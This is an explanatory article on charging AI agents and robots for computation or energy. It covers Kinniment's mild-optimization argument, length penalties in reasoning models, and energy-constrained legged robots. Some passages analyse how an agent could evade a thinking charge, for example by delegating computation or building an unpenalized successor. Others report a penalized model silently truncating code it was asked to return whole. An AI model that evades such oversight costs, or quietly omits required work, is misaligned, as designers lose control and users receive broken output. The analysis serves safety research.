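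The evidence on how well people's rules fit the equation is mixed. Psychologists have often concluded that people think too little before deciding. But Lieder and Griffiths report that people in the dot experiments gather more evidence than would maximize their rewards per second. The two researchers consider it too early to say how close people come to the ideal.

Another difference is that bounded optimality maximizes performance on given hardware, whereas the constrained problem minimizes the computation needed to meet a given success target. An agent solving the constrained problem may therefore leave computing capacity idle, as the hospital robot does when it follows its stored script.

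### Can a cost on thinking protect itself?

Kinniment suggests that penalizing powerful agents for thinking could make them safer. The argument concerns embedded agents, whose thinking is a physical process inside the world they act on, such as a program running on a chip. A designer can therefore include that thinking in what the agent is scored on. If the score penalizes thinking heavily, the agent will settle for a good enough plan instead of searching for the highest-scoring one. Kinniment calls this mild optimization. It matters because designers make mistakes when specifying goals, and a very thorough search is likely to find plans that score well only because of those mistakes.

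The charge will contain mistakes too, because it is hard to define "thinking" so that an agent can't avoid the charge, for example by passing its calculations to another computer. Kinniment argues that even a flawed charge makes the agent search less hard, including for ways around the charge. The agent is initially charged for every plan it considers, so it will tend to carry out the first acceptable one. If most acceptable plans are honest, it will probably pick an honest one.

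We can quantify this with the slot machine. Suppose an agent considers plans in random order, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one plan in 1,000 evades the charge and scores almost 1. A thorough search would find and choose an evasive plan. If the charge is 0.02 for each plan considered, the agent takes the first plan that scores at least 0.8. One plan in five does, so the chance that the chosen plan is evasive is 0.001/0.2, or 0.5%.

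Kinniment also expects that a well-specified penalty for thinking could sometimes lead an agent to switch itself off. An agent solving a set of puzzles would stop once the penalty for further checking outweighed the likely gain. But if the puzzles were too hard or the penalty too high, it would give up immediately.

### Objections to the argument

A commenter on the post asked whether the agent would build a copy of itself that isn't penalized for thinking, since an agent that wants to think efficiently may not want its successors to. Kinniment replied that the post is about exactly this kind of evasion, and that compute use is a deliberately crude measure that will hopefully still make the agent less likely to choose such a plan.

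That reply is convincing for an agent that comes across plans at random and judges each by a single decision. An agent that looks further ahead has a reason to deliberately search for an escape. At a price of 0.02 per draw, the slot-machine agent nets an average of 0.8 per decision. It could net almost 1 if thinking were free, so escaping gains it about 0.2 on every later decision. Finding a one-in-1,000 plan takes 1,000 draws on average and costs 20, so the search saves more than it costs if the agent has more than about 100 decisions left. For the agent with a floor, which needs 9.5 draws per decision, the threshold is about 105 decisions. Raising the price doesn't change that threshold, because it increases the cost of the search and the savings by the same factor.

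Evasive plans may not be rare or hard to find, either. An agent with access to a paid model or a search engine can hand over its thinking with one call.

Kinniment also objects that a single escape ends the restraint. Once the agent can think at no cost, it goes back to searching for the highest-scoring plan. If the chance of escape is 1% at each step, the chance of at least one escape in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the chance per step would have to be about 0.05%. Kinniment concludes that the method would need a very low chance of escape, a limited number of steps or some additional safeguard.

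An agent that evades part of the cost of thinking becomes more likely to evade more of it. If the slot-machine agent avoids three quarters of this cost, reducing it from 0.02 to 0.005, its threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The chance that its next plan is evasive then doubles, from 0.5% to 1%. Kinniment warns that this feedback could cause sudden changes in behavior that designers would find hard to predict.

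It is also difficult to penalize deliberation without penalizing execution. A robot uses computation to choose a route and then to steer along it, and a meter on its processor records both. A penalty on all computation therefore favors plans that take little computation to carry out, such as the hospital robot's stored script, whatever their other merits. A designer might need a large penalty to get a mild search, and the same penalty could push the agent toward crude plans. Kinniment suggests building systems in which all plans take about the same computation to execute, which would be easier for a program that answers questions than for a robot.

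Another commenter proposed using negentropy, roughly the physical order that any process uses up, as the cost instead of computing time or energy. The commenter wrote that the agent would then be "genuinely bounded". In principle, this cost would include thinking done on other machines. But it would also include everything people do as a result of the agent's actions, which Kinniment had already identified as a difficulty. A good measure would include thinking that the agent delegates but not all future human thought.

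In 2016, Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time, in which a neural network decides after each internal step whether to continue, and training penalizes it for the steps it takes. PonderNet, from 2021, used a similar scheme and encouraged the network to try different numbers of steps. Both show that designers can penalize computation, but neither network could pass its work to another program, so they don't show that the penalty would still work on an agent that could. Kinniment describes the post's arguments as rough and exploratory, and does not expect a straightforward version to keep a real agent's search mild.

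## What have length penalties done to language models?

Developers now penalize language models for long reasoning too, and researchers have measured what the models cut back on. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It produces this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token takes computation. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) point out that part of this computation grows with the square of the length, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. If the reasoning doubles in length, that part quadruples. They warn that even a large company could run its model at a loss.

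Some of the text that reasoning models write is unnecessary. When Arora and Zanette asked a small reasoning model for 1 + 1, it wrote more than a page, including passages about apples, Roman numerals and the axioms of arithmetic. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* that models tend to keep double-checking after they have reached the right answer. Their training method, which targets this redundant checking, shortened reasoning by about 50% and lowered accuracy by about 2%.

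### Charging only the right answers

A length penalty is a training term that lowers the model's reward for longer answers. In Arora and Zanette's version, the model answers each training problem eight times, and each answer earns

> R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)), where z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation of length

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer gets no reward at any length. The mean and standard deviation are taken over the lengths of the right answers to the same problem, so z measures how long an answer is compared with those. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z to a number between 0 and 1, and α is the penalty weight. With α = 0.4, a right answer of average length gets a reward of 0.80, one a standard deviation longer gets 0.71, and one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89.

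Comparing the lengths of answers to the same problem avoids penalizing hard problems more just because they need longer reasoning. But the pressure to shorten answers continues at any length, because the average shrinks as the model's answers do, and an answer of average length still earns 0.80.

Suppose the designer instead subtracted 0.4·σ(z) from the reward for every answer, right or wrong. On a problem that the model solves one time in ten, and only with very long reasoning, a long attempt would get an average reward of about 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, while an instant wrong guess would get about 0. The model would learn to give up on hard problems, which is the failure-seeking bias that Roche and colleagues described for time. If the penalty applies only to right answers, the long attempt gets an average of at least 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and is still the better choice.

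Any right answer therefore earns more reward than any wrong one, and length affects only the ranking among right answers. Arora and Zanette prove that the length penalty preserves accuracy in an idealized setting, where the model can learn any mix of responses and at least one response to each problem is right. Moving probability from a wrong response to a right one always raises the reward, so the best policy never answers wrongly. A later version of the paper adds that this policy gives the shortest right answer.

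A real model's answer may often be wrong, and then the reward trades accuracy for length, as any weighted penalty does. Suppose a careful method is right 95% of the time and runs one standard deviation longer than average, while a quick method is right 85% of the time and runs one standard deviation shorter. With α = 0.1, the average reward is 0.88 for the careful method and 0.83 for the quick one. With α = 0.4, it is 0.67 and 0.76. The quick method gets the higher reward once α exceeds about 0.21, so a developer who chose 0.4 would have accepted an 85% success rate without specifying one.

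### What the penalty saved

Arora and Zanette trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), on 3,200 math problems. The table shows the larger model's average token count and accuracy on three tests: grade-school problems (GSM8K), harder standard problems (MATH500) and a competition for strong high-school students (AIME 2024).

| Penalty weight α | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
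|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,626 tokens, 92.6% | 4,044 tokens, 93.3% | 13,173 tokens, 55.7% |
| 0 | 1,346 tokens, 93.6% | 3,340 tokens, 92.7% | 11,725 tokens, 53.7% |
| 0.1 | 813 tokens, 91.7% | 2,824 tokens, 92.1% | 10,893 tokens, 51.3% |
| 0.2 | 249 tokens, 88.9% | 1,978 tokens, 88.3% | 9,209 tokens, 53.3% |
| 0.4 | 106 tokens, 82.3% | 1,719 tokens, 83.3% | 9,832 tokens, 51.3% |

The model shortened its answers most on the easy problems. After training at α = 0.2, it used 85% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 30% fewer on AIME. In the proof, accuracy is preserved, but at α = 0.4 it fell by about ten percentage points on both GSM8K and MATH500. Arora and Zanette suspect that the answers shortened too quickly for the model to adapt. AIME has only 30 problems, so its results are too noisy to show a clear trend.

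More than half of the MATH500 saving at α = 0.1 also appeared at α = 0, where training had no length penalty. The later version of the paper traces this to a quirk in the training software, which gave short correct answers more influence than long ones. When Arora and Zanette fixed it, the saving without a penalty nearly disappeared on average. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) raises a similar doubt about other work, because models trained with little room for text may learn to give short answers even without a penalty. Estimating a penalty's effect fairly requires comparing the results with those from the same training at α = 0.

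Other details of the training can also override the weight. Many methods divide the rewards for each problem by their standard deviation. If all the answers to a problem are right and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. After the division, the shortest answer is ahead of the average by

> (α/2) / (α/√12) = √3

The weight α has cancelled out, so a tiny penalty pushes as hard as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried this, answers quickly got shorter and accuracy fell sharply. *DLER* (2025) argues that the training algorithm affects the results more than the penalty's design does. It uses a crude penalty, giving no reward to any answer over a fixed length.

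### Penalties that adjust themselves

Because a fixed weight is hard to choose, several methods change it during training. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, maximize accuracy subject to a limit on average length. This is a cap on cost, not a success floor. After each training step, the method updates the weight λ:

> new λ = old λ + step size × (average length / target length − 1)

λ rises when answers average more than the target length, such as 6,000 tokens against a target of 4,000, and falls when they average less. The penalty applies only to tokens above the target, so the model gains nothing by making answers shorter than that. Rewards start at +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones and can't go below −1, so this method also, in effect, penalizes length only in right answers.

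On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method cut average length by 62.7% and raised accuracy by 0.8 points across four math competitions. A fixed weight cut length by 57.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. A stronger model with 4 billion parameters had fewer unnecessary tokens to cut. With a target of 12,000 tokens, it used 26.2% fewer tokens and lost 1.0 point. With a target of 8,000, it used 38.4% fewer and lost 5.5 points, almost the same as with a fixed weight, which suggests that adjusting the weight doesn't prevent a loss of accuracy when the target is too low.

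Li and colleagues' method seems to have cut the smaller model's checking roughly in line with everything else in its answers. Phrases such as "recheck" and "wait" fell from 9.4 per answer to 3.7, but the answers shrank from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, so the rate went from about 0.56 phrases per thousand tokens to 0.60. These counts don't clearly support Li and colleagues' description of the method as removing redundant reflection while keeping what is necessary.

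In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a "lazy" length penalty. It applies only when the answer is right, accuracy in training is already improving steadily, and the answer is longer than the shortest right one by more than a set margin. They worry that penalizing length earlier in training would stop the model from exploring ways to solve the problems.

| Method and test | When length costs reward | Tokens | Accuracy |
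|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.1, 7B model, MATH500 | Every right answer | −30% | −1.2 points |
| Li and colleagues, 1.5B model, math | Above a target, with a changing weight | −63% | +0.8 points |
| Li and colleagues, 4B model, math, looser target | Above a target, with a changing weight | −26% | −1.0 point |
| Yuan and colleagues, logic | Long right answers, once accuracy is rising | −40% | +14 points |
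| Yuan and colleagues, math | Long right answers, once accuracy is rising | −33% | Preserved |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and tests differ. Yuan and colleagues also average length over all of training, so their savings include the compute used to train the model as well as to run it.

Length penalties that depend on accuracy come closer to enforcing a success floor. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the penalty's weight according to the model's performance, and cut tokens by more than 50% at comparable accuracy. A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes a method called ASRR that penalizes length only after the model reaches a target accuracy. But the target is an average, so a model could meet it while failing the same hard problems every time, like the hospital robot that never serves the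 distant wing.

### Shortcuts outside the training task

In early 2026, researchers replicated Arora and Zanette's training to look for side effects of the penalty on other work, which accuracy on math tests can't show. They trained two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, on 2,400 of the same math problems with the same reward. They mostly compared α = 0.4 with α = 0 after 100 training steps, and also tested some of Arora and Zanette's own models. Accuracy on a 2025 math competition held up, though this was tested with only one attempt per problem.

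One test gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens containing a single misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors there were. Before training, the model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, its reasoning began with a plan to check paragraph by paragraph, which took far fewer tokens, and it reported no errors. The penalty had therefore changed the model's plan and not just its wording. Asking it to think step by step brought back the word-by-word check.

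The theory of stopping predicts this kind of shortcut when thinking is penalized, but the evidence is slight: one text with one error, and about 100 attempts per model. The researchers put the drop at 2.3 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about one time in fifty. They also compared the penalized model with the untrained one and gave no figure for the same training at α = 0, so some of the drop could come from the math training rather than the penalty.

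The coding test did include that comparison. The researchers asked each model to turn a method (a named block of code within a larger unit called a class) into a separate function and return the full revised code. They ran each task 50 times on each of three models: the original, one trained without a penalty, and their most heavily penalized one, which was trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and 60 more at 0.6. On two tasks, the penalized model's success rate fell substantially. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying the class, but often stopped just before where the old method had been, leaving out everything after it.

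None of the missing code needed changing. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed an edit, the model's performance recovered fully. They concluded that it was skipping rote copying while still doing the essential work. That reading is generous, because the request was for complete, working code, and a user who replaced the old file with the new one would lose part of the program. A second language model could not tell from the first model's reasoning when the code would be incomplete.

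The penalty also made models blunter. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, curt refusals became more common in all three models tested, by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points, and refusals with an explanation became rarer. The share of requests the models complied with changed little and in no consistent direction.

The length penalty had no clear effect on ordinary conversation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with and without the penalty and had each version answer 100 real user requests. A second model judged the answers for confident falsehoods, confusion, hostile tone, and too much or too little information, and found the two sets very similar. However, a test of 100 requests could easily miss a fault that rose from 5% of answers to 10%. The researchers found nothing they considered seriously harmful, but all their models were small, and they could not cut output below about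 15% of its original length. Stronger pressure might produce different shortcuts.

Studies disagree about whether shorter reasoning tells a reader less about what drove the answer. A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question and examines the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. According to the replication, Arora and Zanette found that length penalties made models acknowledge the hint less often, as measured by whether words such as "professor" appeared in the reasoning. The replication counted only reasoning that relied on the hint, and found that models acknowledged it more often, even among answers of equal length. In 2025, MacDermott and colleagues tested whether a monitor could infer a key fact from the reasoning, and found no consistent effect of length penalties after controlling for accuracy. A penalty that conflicts with the task can make reasoning harder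 to read. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a model that had to keep track of coin flips and used abbreviations too ambiguous for a reader to follow.

### Effort settings and token budgets

A length penalty fixes the trade-off during training, but many current models also let the user adjust it. *Effort*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, lists five effort levels from low to max. Most of the models default to high, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. The level affects every token the model produces, including its requests to other software, and is "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate setting puts a hard limit on output.

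Lower effort saves tokens partly by reducing checks. Anthropic warns that at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early in long agent tasks. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort also affects how many files the model reads and how far it goes before consulting the user. At lower effort, the model tends to ask the user for context rather than use tokens to work something out. Asking may be useful or may just make more work for the user, and the token count doesn't show which.

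In another guide, Anthropic says that lower effort leaves a model's core abilities intact, and that a leading model at low or medium effort often outperforms an older one at high effort. Both claims can be true of a model that skips checks it is able to do. The company advises users to test several levels on their own tasks and lower the setting where quality holds. Users who do this are solving the constrained problem by hand and setting the success target themselves. This works only if their tests detect what the model leaves out, such as the missing methods in the coding task.

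Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes another control, a token allowance for a whole task. Effort affects how thoroughly the model reasons about each step, while the budget covers all the steps together. As the allowance runs out, the model is meant to summarize what it has found and finish, instead of stopping in the middle of an action.

Stating a limit in the prompt may have little effect on a model that hasn't learned to follow one. In the later version of their paper, Arora and Zanette asked the original 7-billion-parameter model to answer in fewer than 256 tokens, and it used 3,435 on average. When they allowed 4,096, it used 3,815. Other models respond better. *Agent Contracts* (2026) cites earlier work in which stating a budget in the prompt cut token use by 68% with less than a 5% loss of accuracy, though models often overran tight budgets.

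In several 2026 experiments, the agent therefore receives budget updates as it works. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent is told after each step how many tokens it has left, and must state how many it will use next. Its own reasoning and code count toward the budget, but replies from the software it operates do not. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the agent gets an update after each tenth of its budget and, once nine tenths are gone, an instruction to finish. If it runs out anyway, the system submits the agent's most recent result, which may not be its best.

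An agent with a budget also has to predict how much it will need. *BAGEN* (2026) tests this by asking agents partway through a task whether they can finish within the limit and, if so, what range of tokens they still need. *R^3-Bench* (2026) gives a model one budget of tokens or actions to share across easy, medium and hard problems. Models struggle to divide such a budget well, even when they can see how much remains.

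## What do robots do when energy is the cost?

A robot trained only to succeed at its task tends to waste energy, much as some language models waste tokens. Bohez and colleagues describe a common example called bang-bang control, in which a motor switches rapidly between its extreme settings. This can earn the highest reward in simulation, but on a real machine it uses extra power, wears out parts and causes vibration. To prevent it, they tested having robots use as little effort as possible while keeping their reward above a set minimum.

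### Learning the penalty weight

Their method, which adjusts the penalty weight during training, scores each policy as

> score = λ × (expected reward − floor) − expected cost

Here λ, a Lagrange multiplier, sets how much the task matters relative to the cost. Training repeats three steps. The robot acts under its current policy while the training program records the reward and the cost. The program then adjusts the policy to raise the score. Finally, it raises λ if the reward is below the floor and lowers λ if the reward is above it. Once the reward stays at the floor, λ stops changing, and its value is the trade-off that a designer would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

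Early in training, when the robot can't yet do the task, λ can grow so large that learning becomes unstable. Dividing the score by 1 + λ prevents the instability. The reward then has a weight of λ/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 9, for example, the weights are 90% and 10%. Training begins with almost all the weight on the reward, so the robot learns the task first and then learns to use less energy.

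A robot can meet a minimum average speed by alternating between sprinting and standing still. Bohez and colleagues therefore also tried a λ that varies with the robot's situation, which in effect applies the minimum at every moment. With a single λ, their simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, swung between moving too slowly and too fast during training. It kept closer to the target speed and used slightly less power when λ varied.

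### Standing and walking

For a simulated humanoid, the reward ranged from 0 to 1, the required minimum was 0.9, and the cost was the strength of the robot's control signals. The comparison policies used the task's original reward, either with or without its fixed bonus for gentle control.

| Task | Floor of 0.9, least effort | Original reward | No bonus for gentle control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | reward 0.96, effort 5.6 | reward 0.95, effort 27.5 | reward 0.96, effort 37.2 |
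| Walking | reward 0.87, effort 21.6 | reward 0.96, effort 29.6 | reward 0.95, effort 26.8 |

When standing, the robot with the reward floor used 80% less effort than the one with the original reward, partly by putting its legs closer together. Its reward stayed well above the floor, presumably because standing badly would not have saved effort. But a walking robot can save effort by slowing down, and the humanoid slowed until its reward in the second half of each attempt was 0.903, almost exactly the floor. Its average reward over the whole attempt was lower because that includes the start, when the robot is still finding its balance.

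Adding an effort term to a reward does not guarantee less effort. The walking robot used more effort with the bonus for gentle control than without it. Bohez and colleagues suggest that this happened because the original reward combines its terms in a way that changes which behavior scores best.

Bohez and colleagues also tried fixed penalty weights on the Minitaur's motor power, with a reward that stopped increasing once the robot reached 0.5 meters per second.

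| Method | Average speed (m/s) | Average power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.003 | 0.00 | 61 |
| Fixed weight of 0.001 | 0.63 | 251 |
| Fixed weight of 0.0003 | 0.63 | 333 |
| Fixed weight of 0.0001 | 0.76 | 808 |
| Floor of 0.5 m/s | 0.55 | 143 |

With the heaviest penalty, the robot again stood still, although its motors drew 61 watts. Standing still seems to have been a mistake even by the robot's own scoring rule. At a weight of 0.003, standing scores 0 − 0.003 × 61 = −0.18, while walking on 143 watts would have scored about 0.5 − 0.003 × 143 = 0.07. A likely explanation is that a robot's first clumsy steps use a lot of power for very little speed, so under a heavy penalty it learns to stop moving before it learns to walk. The learned multiplier avoids this by putting nearly all the weight on speed at first.

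Training with a floor did not always find the lowest power, either. With a floor of 0.1 meters per second, the robot averaged 127 watts. With a floor of 0.3, it averaged 90 watts at 0.34 meters per second, and that way of walking would have met the lower floor too.

Bohez and colleagues also trained a single policy to walk at any commanded speed up to 0.5 meters per second. At the top speed it used 361 watts, two and a half times as much as the policy trained for that speed alone. It sped up by taking longer strides, whereas the way of moving that uses the least energy changes with speed.

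### Gaits that emerge from saving energy

Horses walk at low speeds, trot at medium speeds and gallop at high ones, and biologists have long suspected that they switch gaits to save energy. In 2021, Fu, Kumar and colleagues, in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether a robot would discover such gaits by itself. They trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, with a reward made up of three terms:

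> forward term = −20 × |speed − target speed| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)²
>
> energy term = −0.04 × the sum over all joints of torque × joint velocity
>
> survival term = 20 × target speed

Torque is the turning force that a motor applies to a joint, and torque times joint velocity is mechanical power in watts. The design uses fixed weights and sets no minimum level of success. Missing the target speed by 0.1 meters per second carries a 2-point penalty, so the robot should accept that error if it saves more than 50 watts.

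The survival term removes the incentive to stand still. A motionless robot loses 20 points for each meter per second it falls short of the target speed and gains the same total for surviving, so it scores zero. A robot moving at the target speed scores 20 times that speed, minus the energy penalty.

The robot learned a different gait at each speed. The table compares its energy use in simulation with that of a standard controller, which plans ahead using a model of the robot and follows a hand-set footfall pattern.

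| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per meter | Energy per meter, standard controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot after another | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot, diagonal pairs of feet together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, in the air for about half of each cycle | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The savings range from 65% for the walk to 3% for the bounce. Both controllers used the same gait at each speed, so the savings don't show that the robot chose the right gait. The standard controller does not optimize how the legs swing, which probably explains much of the difference in energy use between the controllers. Fu and colleagues got better evidence on the choice of gait by running the standard controller's three gaits at various speeds. Each gait was the most efficient only within a certain range of speeds, and the learned policies used the most efficient gait at all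 three target speeds.

The gaits kept the same order of footfalls on a real robot, a Unitree A1. A policy trained on rougher ground took irregular steps on rocks and loose planks, as animals do.

In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) come closer to isolating the effect of energy. They trained one policy for all speeds and varied the weight on a reward for using little energy per unit of distance. With a weight of 0, the robot bounced at every speed. With a weight of 1, it walked up to about 1.1 meters per second and then trotted, with all four feet briefly leaving the ground above about 1.7 meters per second. With a weight of 1.5, it stopped moving when commanded to go faster than 1.9 meters per second, so even a reward based on energy per distance can make a robot stand still if its weight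 is too high.

### Falls as another explanation

Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024) argue in *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions* that animals and robots change gaits primarily to avoid falling, rather than to save energy. They cite earlier research which found that horses switch from trotting to galloping at a speed where galloping uses more energy than trotting. The switch reduces the peak forces on the horse's muscles and bones.

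At higher speeds on flat ground, their simulated robot used less energy and could withstand harder sideways pushes when it switched from a walk to a trot. They then had it cross a row of gaps, each 14 to 20 centimeters wide, with only 14 centimeters of ground between them. The robot trotted up to the gaps and then began to pronk, or jump with all four feet at once. Its cost of transport, which is power divided by the product of weight and speed, rose from 0.84 to 0.93.

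Shafiee and colleagues also trained 64 policies with different weights on avoiding falls, saving energy and limiting the force of the feet on the ground. The best policy had a high weight on avoiding falls and low weights on the other two. It crossed 99.25% of the gaps and used more energy after changing gait than before. Two other policies that crossed more than 98% used less energy after the change, even though they were trained with no weight on saving energy.

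These results are weaker evidence about falling than they may appear. In the gap tests, the reward for avoiding falls was a reward for forward progress, which a robot can make only if it stays upright. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of rewarding a robot for avoiding falls from the effect of rewarding it for getting across. All 16 policies with no weight on this term stood still, which is unsurprising because nothing else in the reward favored moving.

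### Can behavior reveal the cost?

An observer who sees a robot switch from walking to trotting can't tell whether it is saving energy or avoiding falls, because on flat ground the switch reduces both costs.

Measuring the robot's energy use may not answer the question. When Shafiee and colleagues forced their robot to keep trotting, it crossed the gaps only 13% of the time. An agent that minimized energy subject to a success floor of 0.95 would therefore have to stop trotting too, and its energy use could rise just as much. Conversely, the two policies whose energy use fell were not rewarded for saving energy.

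An experimenter can find out which cost a robot minimizes by changing the cost and seeing whether the behavior changes, as Liang and colleagues did by removing the energy term. Another way is to test the robot where the possible costs favor different actions. For example, the hospital robot that hands its sample to a porter could be minimizing energy or maximizing its chance of success. Offering it a plan that uses less energy but succeeds slightly less often would help distinguish the two, whereas watching it repeat the handover would not.

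### Saving energy only where the task allows

More recent methods try to avoid choosing a penalty weight, because a weight that works for one task can fail for another. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025), a weight of 0.1 on energy worked well for a simulated dog that had to walk, but with the same weight, a dog that had to run learned to crawl instead.

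Their method, PEGrad, computes one gradient for the task and another for energy. Each gradient is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters improves task performance or energy use fastest. PEGrad then removes the part of the energy gradient that lies along the task gradient. The remainder lowers energy use without affecting the task, at least for very small steps. If it is larger than the task gradient, PEGrad shrinks it to the same size.

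Suppose a policy has two parameters. The task gradient would raise the first by 2, while the energy gradient would lower the first by 3 and raise the second by 4. PEGrad drops the energy gradient's change to the first parameter and shrinks its change to the second from 4 to 2, so both parameters rise by 2. Adding the two gradients would have lowered the first parameter by 1 and made the robot worse at its task.

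In simulation, PEGrad reduced energy use by an average of 64% compared with no energy penalty, with similar task performance. On a real Unitree Go2 robot walking at half a meter per second, the PEGrad policy drew 19.7% less current and applied 15.8% less torque than a policy with a carefully tuned penalty. When the robot was standing, the policy with the tuned penalty drew slightly less current.

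PEGrad puts task performance first and uses energy only to choose between behaviors that perform equally well. A robot trained this way therefore can't give up some performance for longer battery life, as a robot that only has to meet a success target could when it exceeds that target.

In *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, Mahankali, Lee and colleagues also put the task first, but with a constraint. They train one policy on the task alone and require a second policy to match its reward while using as little energy as possible. The required performance is therefore the best found so far. On rough ground, the second policy did at least as well at the task as a robot trained with a tuned energy penalty, and used less energy. A robot trained with no energy term performed poorly there, which suggests that having to save energy can also help a robot learn the task.

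### A cap on energy

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, reverse the constrained problem by capping energy and maximizing task reward within the cap. Their robot, BRUCE, is a humanoid 70 centimeters tall and weighing 4.8 kilograms. A learned multiplier enforces the cap, which for walking at 0.1 meters per second was 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts. A second constraint keeps the gait symmetrical, because without it the robot walked unnaturally.

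| Controller on the real robot | Speed (m/s) | Motor power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| ECO, with a cap on energy | 0.122 | 1.75 |
| Reinforcement learning with an energy penalty | 0.126 | 3.91 |
| Planning ahead with a model of the robot | 0.124 | 9.12 |

With the cap, the robot walked with straighter knees and lighter steps, and its body shook less. In simulated tests, it resisted pushes about as well as the robot with the penalty. Huang and colleagues tried nine weights for that penalty, but none gave a satisfactory balance, because low weights saved little energy and high ones made the robot fall often.

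The designers also had to search for the cap. A robot trained without one used about 100 joules, so they tried caps of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 and looked for the lowest at which the robot still stayed on its feet for nearly the whole attempt. Training enforced the energy cap, but the designers effectively set a success floor by choosing the lowest cap that still let the robot do the job.

The difference between a cap and a floor matters more when conditions change. If someone puts a heavy box on the robot's back, a robot with a success floor will use more energy to maintain the required performance. A robot with a cap must slow down or risk falling, because its energy limit was set for an unloaded robot. A robot that puts the task first will use whatever energy maximizes performance, and one with a fixed penalty may carry on or stop, depending on the size of the penalty. Huang and colleagues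 recognize the problem for stairs, where a robot must lift its feet higher than on flat ground, and suggest relaxing the cap when the robot expects to climb.

### What counts as energy?

These experiments measure energy in different ways. Mechanical power, torque times joint velocity, is zero when a motor holds a load still. But the motor needs current to hold the load, and the current heats its wires. The heating power is current squared times resistance, so 20 amps through 0.2 ohms produces 80 watts.

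Mechanical power can be negative. Suppose the same motor applies 10 newton-meters of torque while its joint turns at 5 radians per second. Raising a load takes 50 watts of mechanical power, and lowering it gives −50 watts, since the load is pushing the motor. The electrical power is the mechanical power plus the 80 watts lost as heat, so raising the load takes 130 watts and lowering it takes 30 watts.

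| Measure | Holding still | Raising | Lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque × velocity, with its sign | 0 W | 50 W | −50 W |
| Torque × velocity, ignoring the sign | 0 W | 50 W | 50 W |
| Torque alone, ignoring the sign | 10 N·m | 10 N·m | 10 N·m |
| Electrical power | 80 W | 130 W | 30 W |

Fu and colleagues use mechanical power with its sign, so lowering the body reduces the robot's measured energy use even when the battery is supplying power. Liang and colleagues ignore the sign because braking does not recharge the robot, and Huang and colleagues also ignore it. Both measures are zero when a robot crouches motionless on bent knees. The Minitaur's 61 watts while standing still came from a model of the motors' electrical behavior.

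Peri and colleagues use torque alone because current is roughly proportional to it, and mechanical power can understate the current when a motor pushes hard but barely moves. But total torque ignores how the motors share a load. One motor applying 10 newton-meters has the same total torque as two motors applying 5 each. Halving the current quarters the heat from each motor, so the two motors together give off 40 watts instead of 80.

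Mahankali and colleagues fitted their power formula to a real robot's battery use. The formula adds mechanical power, a heat term that grows with the square of the torque, and a constant 42 watts, and it limits the credit for braking. Nearly every step would lower the energy score under this formula alone, so a robot could improve its score by ending the attempt early, for example by falling over. To prevent this, they added a survival bonus of 200 per step, which keeps the energy score positive as long as the estimated power is below 200 watts.

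### Energy and speed

In most of these experiments, someone commanded the robot's speed. A delivery robot with a success floor and no deadline would have to choose its own, and the choice depends on whether its meter includes the power it uses just by being switched on. Suppose a robot uses 42 watts when idle and another 100v² watts to move at v meters per second. These figures are only for illustration. The energy per meter is

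> (42 + 100v²) / v = 42/v + 100v

The energy per meter is lowest at v = √0.42, or about 0.65 meters per second, where it is 130 joules. If only the power for moving is measured, the measured energy per meter is 100v, which always falls as the robot slows down. At 0.01 meters per second, the measured energy would be 1 joule per meter, while the battery would supply about 4,200. The robot would take almost three hours to cover 100 meters, compared with under three minutes at 0.65 meters per second.

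A deadline would stop the robot from creeping along. Counting idle power would too, and it would bring the measured energy closer to what the battery supplies.

### Wear, noise and impact

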